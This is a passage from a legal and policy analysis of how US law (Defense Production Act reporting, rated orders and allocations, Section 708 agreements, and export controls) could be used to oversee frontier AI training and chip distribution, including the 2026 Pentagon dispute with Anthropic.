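BIS's questions would have covered the subjects in Biden's order, along with any "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS would have asked who held the weights but did not propose to collect them. It estimated that complying would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, at least 20 times as long as an ordinary survey takes. That is still only about two months of one employee's time, which a company that trains frontier models can easily spare.

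The proposal would have allowed a company to finish a training run before reporting it. A company that decided on April 16 to begin a month-long run would not have had to mention it until July 15, two months after the run had ended, and its detailed answers would have reached BIS in mid-August at the earliest. The proposal also would not have required companies to wait for BIS before training or releasing a model. An administration that wanted warning of a dangerous model would need to require earlier reports, such as a notice before each run, and Section 705 does not appear to rule that out.

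BIS never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the instruction to collect AI reports but not the underlying power. BIS holds that power under a 2012 executive order that covers the DPA in general, and its survey rules remain in force, so it could send AI companies another questionnaire without a new order from the president.

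### Who would have to report today

As calculated earlier, a cluster at the reporting threshold needs about 29 days for a reportable training run at 40 percent of its top speed. A cluster half as fast would need about 58 days, and one a quarter as fast about 116, which is still a practical length for a training run. Officials who tracked only the large clusters would miss some hardware that can produce a reportable model, so they would also need reports on training runs.

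Small details in the definition of a cluster strongly affect who must report. Biden's order covered only machines in a single data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the network speed to 300 and dropped the reference to a single data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several linked sites. BIS also told companies to ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that lets chipmakers advertise twice the normal speed.

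The threshold of 10^20 operations per second did not specify a numerical precision. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its top speed was 9.9 × 10^19 at 16 bits, just under the threshold, but nearly double the threshold at 8 bits. The difference soon stopped mattering for xAI, which doubled the number of chips within months, but it would matter to a company with 60,000 H100s, which would exceed the threshold only at 8 bits. With Nvidia's later B200 chip, about 45,000 are enough to reach the threshold even at 16 bits.

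A lot of existing hardware would qualify. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, enough for 150 clusters of the minimum size, although many of those chips sit in smaller groups and others in much larger ones. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. A tenth of that capacity would complete a reportable training run in about three weeks. Meta, xAI and the big cloud companies almost certainly own clusters above the threshold. A developer that only rents a cluster may not "possess" it, but would still have to report its training runs.

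The list of models is harder to draw up, because most of the leading American companies no longer publish their training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, well below the threshold. In September of that year, BIS wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at several times 10^26. Given the hardware they now have, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would almost certainly have to report the training of their best current models. Their smaller and cheaper models may fall below the threshold, even those that are more capable than the flagship models of 2024.

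The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A Chinese developer would therefore normally have nothing to report, however large its model. An American company's data center in Norway would be covered if the company ran it as a branch, but perhaps not if a separate Norwegian subsidiary owned it.

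BIS's proposed definition of training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the compute in that process is used to generate the attempts, and BIS did not specify whether to count it. It also did not specify whether a company should count this later training as part of the original run. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, so any new rule would have to settle both points.

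### Is a safety report part of an industrial survey?

The main objection to the AI reports is that officials presented safety regulation as a survey, and that the reports had no connection to what Mehra calls the DPA's traditional goals, such as raising production and building stockpiles.

The statute's wording answers part of the objection. Congress allowed the president to require reports "by regulation", so a standing rule is not in itself suspect. Congress also wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which implies that it covers other things too. The duty to keep records of rated orders is permanent, so ongoing AI reports are unusual for a survey but not for a requirement under Section 705.

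The history complicates both sides' arguments. A 1953 amendment, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, dealt with information that the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War, had obtained under Section 705. In the section's early years, then, the government used it to police businesses as well as to study them. But the government could demand a company's prices because the DPA then authorized price controls, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The act has never had a title on software safety, so a question about safety must serve one of the act's remaining purposes.

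BIS tried to justify each group of questions in the Federal Register. It wrote that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. Officials therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, and whether the government should stimulate their development. This is an ordinary argument about supply, and it easily justifies questions about clusters and training runs.

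BIS's case for asking about reliability and security is nearly as good. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause a fatal accident if used in a weapon, and one that an enemy can disable or manipulate is of little use to the armed forces. Quality has always been part of industrial capacity. The 2026 survey of 3D printing is almost entirely about quality, because a printed part that fails its tests adds nothing to military supply.

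BIS's argument is weakest for requiring reports on tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. BIS said that the government had to prepare the defense industry for hostile use of AI, and might need to invest in countermeasures or in protection against theft. Such tests are relevant to defense, since an agency that plans to buy vaccines or cyber defenses should know what attackers will soon be able to do. But the same reasoning would let BIS question any company whose product might help an enemy, which comes close to removing the limit on the purposes for which it can collect information. Congress may strengthen BIS's position through a DPA renewal bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events.

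Officials also weakened their own case by describing the reports' purpose differently in public. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, said when it announced the proposed rule that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A challenger would quote both statements and point to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court stopped the department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its official reason did not match the evidence of why it had acted. The AI case is less extreme, because BIS openly stated its interest in safety in the proposal, and a defense buyer has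 good reason to care about safety.

The duty is also easier to defend because it did not require any company to run a test, reach a passing score or delay a release. The proposal covered only the results of red-team tests a company had conducted, which might even have encouraged a company worried about its results to test less. A rule requiring particular tests would be much closer to regulation, and no wording in Section 705 clearly supports one.

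Courts have generally been lenient about government demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. The Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. Questions about the size and location of clusters and the size of training runs should meet that standard, and questions about reliability and theft probably would too. A judge might well strike out the request for "other information" about national security risks, because it is vague and only loosely related to industrial supply.

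### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

A company could also argue that the reporting requirement forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects people from having to express the government's message, and courts have extended some of that protection to businesses that must publish information about themselves. The compelled speech would be the report, so the argument does not depend on whether an AI model's output is speech.

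Two decisions by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, issued shortly before BIS published its proposal, give the objection some force. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. The state could demand the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and pushed them to restrict what children could see. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are based in California or Washington State, which are both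 in the Ninth Circuit, so a lawsuit by any of them could easily reach that court.

The government has good answers to the constitutional objection. Businesses routinely report their taxes, accidents, emissions and finances to federal agencies, and courts seldom regard this as a constitutional problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the commission would see them. BIS would likewise keep AI reports to itself. The California laws also targeted what people could read and see online, whereas BIS mostly wanted information about hardware, security and weapons.

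The objection is therefore unlikely to succeed against a requirement to report chip counts or a training run's total operations. A test score is also a fact, although the order's list of red-team subjects included the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", which comes closer to the content of speech. The objection is strongest if BIS asks a company to assess in its own words how dangerous its model is, which closely resembles the assessment the Ninth Circuit rejected. BIS could avoid most of the problem by asking which tests the company ran and what the results were, and having BIS staff judge the danger.

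## Can Defense Production Act orders allocate computing power or stop its use?

Title I of the DPA is more coercive than a Section 705 survey, because rated orders and allocations can change what a company does, while a company that answers a survey can carry on with its work. Title I works well when the government needs computing power for itself, but is much less suited to keeping it from someone else. A court would probably uphold an order stopping a training run only if officials needed the machines for another purpose.

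### Priority for the government's orders

Every use of Title I must promote the national defense. The act's broad definition of that term also covers stockpiling and "any directly related activity", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. Before an agency can use Title I for a program, a cabinet secretary must determine that the program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The defense secretary makes that determination for military programs, the energy secretary for energy programs, and the homeland security secretary for most others. A project that uses AI to find security flaws in power plants' software would easily qualify.

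The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the president two separate powers. The first, the priority power, lets him require suppliers to perform defense contracts before others and require anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. The second lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The priority power excludes employment contracts, so officials can require a cloud company to fill defense orders first but cannot require an engineer to work for them.

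The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders, which CustomsMobile reproduces, set two levels of priority. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of DO and unrated orders. Each order must carry a rating, a signature and a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order, but in an emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours. A supplier that accepts must use the same rating to buy what it needs to fill the order. If a cloud company needed extra chips to fill a rated order, its purchase from Nvidia would therefore get priority too, although the act does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

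Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse a rated order in these cases:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item itself.

The exception for a supplier's own use matters most for AI, because a developer that trains on its own chips and has not rented any out in the past two years could refuse an order for computing time. Amazon and Microsoft could not use this exception because they rent computing power to customers.

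### A rated order that displaces a training run

Suppose a cloud company rents an entire cluster of 100,000 H100 chips to one developer for the 29-day training run of 10^26 operations calculated earlier. A federal agency wants half the chips for 60 days to look for flaws in utilities' software.

1. The agency, whose program already has a cabinet secretary's approval, sends a DO-rated order with a start date and offers the company's normal price.
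2. The company looks for spare capacity, because it has to delay other customers only if it cannot otherwise meet the date.
3. It finds none. It rents out such machines all the time and the agency accepts its terms, so it has no ground for refusal.
4. On day ten of the run, the company hands 50,000 chips to the agency. The developer's remaining 19 days of work now take 38, and the run ends on day 48.
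5. The developer probably cannot collect damages for the delay. Section 707 of the act protects anyone who complies with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Courts have read that protection broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered airliners late after putting Vietnam War production first. A federal appeals court held that the protection could cover informal government requests as well as formal ratings.

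The order delays the developer by 19 days but provides little oversight. The agency learns nothing about the model and sets no conditions on it, and the developer can still finish on time if it finds another cloud company with room. Officials could try to block the developer by renting the whole cluster and leaving it idle. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $139 million for 29 days, which the government could afford. But Commerce's rules forbid anyone to use a rated order to get more than they need or to get it sooner than they need it. A purchase with no real use would also be open to the objection that defeated the census question, that the official reason was not the true one.

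### Forbidding a run the government does not want to buy

The priority power cannot forbid a training run, because it applies only when there is a contract to prioritize. The allocation power is broader, at least as written. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* contains Commerce's rules for three kinds of order. A set-aside reserves capacity for future rated orders. An allotment limits how much of a resource a particular use may have, which resembles a cap on compute. A directive can require a company to stop making a product or prohibit it from using a particular facility, which resembles a halt on compute use.

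Commerce's rules make such orders hard to justify for safety reasons. The department may allocate only when rated orders cannot meet a defense need, or when they would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must write a plan that describes the supply problem and estimates the effect on the civilian market. Each order needs an end date and must spread the burden equitably among suppliers, so an order aimed at a single cloud company would look suspect. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the commerce secretary must also make the scarcity findings described earlier, and the president must approve them. This requirement probably covers rented computing, because the act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, though a government lawyer might argue that rented computing is a service and not a "material".

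Commerce could rewrite its rules, but the statute requires notice and comment. A court would then have to decide what "allocate" means. The government could point out that the main grant of power does not mention shortages. It lets the president allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. National defense includes protecting infrastructure that a dangerous model might help to attack.

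The history of the phrase favors a narrower reading. Congress took it from a Second World War statute that applied when defense needs would cause a shortage. In 1942 the War Production Board used its wartime powers to close most of the country's gold mines, a lawful industry, but it did so to free miners and equipment for metals more useful to the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners no compensation. In *Steuart v. Bowles* (1944), the Court upheld an order that cut off fuel oil deliveries to a dealer who had broken the rationing rules. It added that the case would be quite different if the government's reasons had nothing to do with distributing fuel efficiently.

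An order to stop a training run because the finished model might be dangerous would have that weakness, and the major questions doctrine would make it worse. The government would have a stronger case if it actually needed the chips. During a large cyberattack, for instance, a directive could divert the biggest clusters to defensive work for a month, which would stop private training on them for that time.

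A separate provision of Title I lets the president allocate equipment to maximize domestic energy supplies. He must first find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential to building or maintaining energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead otherwise. Data center developers who build their own power plants compete with utilities for turbines and transformers. The energy secretary could send that equipment to utilities first, which would slow construction of new data centers without affecting those already running.

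### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The most serious attempt to use Title I on an AI developer aimed to remove safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days.

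Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that the government's power under the law depended on exactly what it demanded. The government could easily require priority access to Claude as Anthropic sells it to everyone else. It regularly buys software and IT services this way, and nobody was disputing that power.

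The government would have a harder time demanding Claude without the contractual restrictions. It could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. It could also cite Commerce's rule that a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

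An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards is the hardest to justify under the act. The act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which gives the government some support, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. On this point, Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found no clear statement in the act that a company must accept orders for things it does not ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view.

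Rozenshtein also compared an order to retrain a model with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which expressly authorizes compulsion, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something it fundamentally opposes. If training a model is an editorial choice, such an order might also violate the First Amendment.

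Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to AI CERTs. The Pentagon has not announced any DPA order against Anthropic, so no court has tested these arguments. Rozenshtein had noted earlier that the threats of a DPA order and a supply-chain-risk label were hard to reconcile, since a DPA order would have implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to the military.

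The episode shows the risk of using the allocation power for safety. Baker found that the government had barely used the power since the Korean War, so officials have few modern precedents for any conditions they want to impose. A broad reading would also give more power to any president, whatever their aims. If the president can attach safety tests to the use of a cluster, he can probably also order a developer to supply its model without restrictions.

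### How H.R. 7688 would change Title I

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would narrow Title I in two ways. It would delete the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to deem an order necessary for national defense. That would probably change little, because the president would still decide what is necessary. The bill would also let the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Such controls could last a year, and the president could extend them once by up to 180 days.

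The bill adds the emergency conditions only to the subsection on the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes them as applying to Title I's priority power in general, but the text supports the narrower reading. On that reading, the agency in the example above could still take half the cluster without an emergency. If the subsection covers a national limit on the chips available for training, that limit would require an emergency and would end within about 18 months. The time limit would probably be the stronger restraint, because the president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

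Other parts of the bill would strengthen Title I by raising the maximum fine for violating it from $10,000 to $100,000 and letting agencies waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. An agency might use that waiver to set aside the grounds on which a developer can now refuse an order.

The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, four months after the House committee approved it, and the September stopgap law extended the existing act instead.

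### Federal money with conditions

Title III lets the government offer companies money, and those that want it must accept the government's terms. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations that allow the Energy Department to support grid infrastructure, large-scale energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the president must find that a resource is essential to national defense and that industry cannot supply it in time without help. The department can then use grants, loans, purchase commitments and equity investments. The grid determination covers transformers, transmission lines and conductors, all of which large data centers need.

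Officials could write oversight terms into these deals. In return for help paying for a substation, a data center operator might agree to report its computing capacity, admit inspectors or reduce its power use on request. Because the operator would have agreed to the terms, the government would avoid most of the arguments about compulsion under Title I.

But the government has little money to offer, and energy companies have received most of what it has announced. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, up to $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) adds up to $150 million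 for refineries. The total is up to $742 million, about three-quarters of the $1 billion that Congress provided for the DPA in 2025. AI companies' annual capital spending is approaching a thousand times that sum, so a large developer that disliked the conditions could easily do without the money.

Buying shares might give the government more influence. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to use Title III to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The deal would make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. A similar stake in a struggling cloud company could give officials some say over its customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Title III does not explicitly authorize equity investments, and H.R. 7688 would forbid any that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company.

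### Agreements among the companies

AI companies might be willing to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and competitors who agree to limit output usually cannot defend the agreement by showing that it had a good purpose. A Lawfare article warns that courts might treat a joint pause on AI development this way. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

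Section 708 of the DPA provides a defense against such lawsuits for companies that join a voluntary agreement the president has initiated. An agreement on AI would go through these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. An official whom the Senate has confirmed consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), obtains the attorney general's approval, and invites the companies to talk.
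3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs, with a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, under active government supervision. The attorney general or the supervising official can end it at any time.

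Under such an agreement, the leading developers could promise not to start a training run above a certain size until they had completed particular safety tests. The government would have to show that the agreement helped provide for the national defense, most obviously by protecting critical infrastructure. A company that declined to join would be free to continue.

The protection is also limited. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that Congress replaced full antitrust immunity with a defense in 1975, so a company can still be sued and must prove that it followed the agreement. The defense probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws. It also would not protect the four companies for the conduct alleged in the September lawsuit, because it applies only to agreements that the president initiated.

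FEMA used Section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate production and distribution. President Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, FEMA published a draft agreement on May 19, and the agreement took effect in August. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, but the alternatives, an FTC advisory opinion or a Justice Department business review, often take months too, according to Just Security.

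The government has not announced a Section 708 agreement on AI. The Institute for Law & AI suggested one in 2024, but public debate in 2026 has mostly concerned a new exemption. Senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Section 708 would let the president act without a new law, but only with the cooperation of antitrust officials, who currently suspect that the companies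 want to shut out competitors.

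## What can export controls require of chips, data centers and cloud providers?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets officials require companies to get a license before they act, a power officials largely lack under the DPA. BIS already uses ECRA to decide who abroad may have advanced AI chips. A license can also set conditions on who uses the chips, how the owner secures them and where the resulting models may go. But ECRA gives officials very little power over chips that stay in the United States, and until November 2026 it gave them almost as little over foreign customers who rented chips over the internet.

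### Items, exports and transfers

ECRA covers "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Technology is information, such as a chip's design, that is needed to develop, make or use something. The act applies to exports, deemed exports, reexports (shipments between foreign countries) and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move.

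US export controls also cover many foreign-made products. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every leading chip factory does. Without this rule, the controls would not cover most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

Many license requirements depend on what the item can do. BIS rates AI chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For Nvidia's H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The figure is the same at 8 bits, so a TPP threshold avoids the ambiguity over precision in the proposed DPA reports. BIS controls chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, along with some slower chips that have high performance for their area.

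Other requirements depend on the recipient or the purpose. According to the Institute for Law & AI, BIS added major Chinese AI chip companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2022 because of their links to the Chinese military. "Catch-all" rules require a license for almost any item if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

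BIS also restricts what Americans do, even when they export nothing. Americans and American companies need a license to "support" certain foreign weapons programs, the military intelligence services of certain countries, or the production of some advanced chips in China. Support includes any contract, service or job that the American knows may assist the forbidden activity. A cloud company that knowingly used chips in Texas to train a model for a foreign bioweapons program would probably need a license. But Congress limited this power to a short list of military and weapons subjects, so BIS could not use it to require licenses for ordinary commercial training.

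Information that anyone can freely obtain is generally exempt from export controls. A company that posts its model weights online for anyone to download has "published" them, so BIS normally can no longer control them. The exemption helps BIS avoid conflict with the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government would have a better case for restricting weights than source code, because people cannot read weights and so weights do not communicate anything.

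Section 4817 of ECRA creates a separate process for technologies that the lists do not yet cover. Several departments jointly identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether foreign countries are already developing the technology and whether controls would work, and they must take public comments. The Commerce Department then sets the controls. The act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS stopped sorting technologies into the two categories after finding that this sometimes delayed controls.

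### What a license can demand

BIS can refuse a license, so it can also name the terms on which it will grant one. The most detailed example is a rule on chip sales to China that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers them case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The exporter must first meet a long set of conditions, which between them resemble most of the measures an AI overseer might want:

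| Measure | What the exporter must do or accept |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Customer identification | Obtain the Chinese buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, and send them to BIS |
| Inspection | Have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment |
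| Conditions on use | Confirm that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them, describe the buyer's physical security, and verify that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
| Cap | Keep total sales to China and Macau to half of American sales of the same chip, measured in TPP |

These conditions are less strict than they look. The laboratory confirms only the chips' performance and does not check how they are later used, and the rule does not require a safety test of any model. The cap also allows large sales. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China, enough for five clusters that could each finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

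The buyer's promises are harder to check than to obtain. ECRA authorizes BIS to inspect a buyer before granting a license and to verify afterward that the goods are where they should be, but its officers need the host government's cooperation, which China gives sparingly. The American exporter must therefore vouch for conduct inside a Chinese data center that neither it nor BIS can easily observe.

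The penalties give exporters a strong reason to be careful. A willful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale of $500 million in chips could therefore cost the seller $1 billion, far more than the fine for ignoring a DPA survey.

In October 2024, BIS also extended its "validated end user" program to data centers in certain countries. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, an operator that met high standards of physical and computer security could then receive chips under a general authorization, without a separate license for each shipment. Participants must agree to on-site reviews by American officials. This gives BIS the access that its DPA survey rules do not provide, before any dispute arises.

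### Letters before rules

BIS can impose a license requirement without writing a rule by sending an is-informed letter. It can send one, confidentially, if it believes an export might contribute to a forbidden use or reach a forbidden user. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter about certain chips bound for China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. The requirement applied immediately and covered civilian as well as military buyers. Six weeks later, BIS put broader controls on advanced chips into a public rule.

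Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and that public restrictions often follow. A letter lets BIS stop a shipment while it drafts a public rule, but the recipient's competitors may not learn what BIS considers dangerous until that rule appears.

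After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall just outside the limits and sold the new versions to China. BIS took a year to restrict those versions. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later promised to control any similar redesign "the very next day." In April 2025 BIS again used a letter, to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the revised limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and by July the administration had agreed to let the sales resume.

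The H20 case also shows how hard it is to enforce legal limits on license conditions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain Chinese sales in return for licenses, although ECRA forbids any fee for considering a license application. Neither company had much reason to sue, because each valued the license more than the revenue it gave up.

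Section 4817 is a second legal basis for letters. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But in the text on FindLaw, this power applies to technology that officials have already identified through the process described above, which includes public comment. A letter about technology that hasn't been through that process is easier to challenge. BIS cited Section 4817 in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's models.

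### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major export rule would have required licenses to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain security measures.

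The rule divided countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could get chips for use in those countries with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, was in a middle tier, where each country had a default limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count against that limit.

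Cloud companies could avoid the country limits by qualifying for a data center authorization. An authorized American company could build in middle-tier countries without separate licenses, but it had to keep at least half its AI computing capacity in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. BIS thus used permission to build abroad to influence how much companies built in the United States.

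The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Developers would have needed a license to send unpublished weights to most countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

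BIS then took 18 months to remove the text from its regulations. Because the rule had also codified some of BIS's earlier guidance, the delay left exporters unsure which parts still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales required a license wherever the subsidiary was. Administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed.

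### The chip rules in force

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and set out its replacement. The new rule took effect that day, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment beforehand. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

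The rules for advanced chips now depend on where the chips go and who controls the recipient:

| Destination or recipient | License requirement |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | Required. BIS considers H200-class chips case by case under the January conditions and presumes refusal for better ones |
| Other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran | Required, with a presumption of refusal |
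| Companies from any of these places, wherever they operate | Required, with a presumption of refusal |
| The Gulf states and other countries on BIS's older lists of concern | Required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting duties |
| Most other countries | Not required for the destination alone |

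The five countries in the fifth row are new, and BIS considers them unusually likely to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Monthly reports replace a license there, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS will therefore receive regular information about American companies' chips in Malaysia, but nothing comparable about their chips in Texas. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion.

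The rule dropped the general list entry that controlled model weights, but BIS could still restrict a particular transfer of unpublished weights because of the recipient or the intended use.

### Chips that never leave the country

If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to an American company, which installs them in Texas and trains a model with American staff, nobody exports anything. BIS therefore has no export license to deny or attach conditions to, no matter how large the cluster or how dangerous the model. If the company hires foreign engineers, it may need a license before showing them controlled technology, such as the design of an advanced chip, but not merely because they use a computer that contains such a chip.

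Redrafting the regulations cannot fully close this gap, because exports, reexports and in-country transfers all involve a foreign country or a foreign national. Officials could regulate the finished model when the developer offers it to foreigners, but by then the training is over.

### Renting instead of buying

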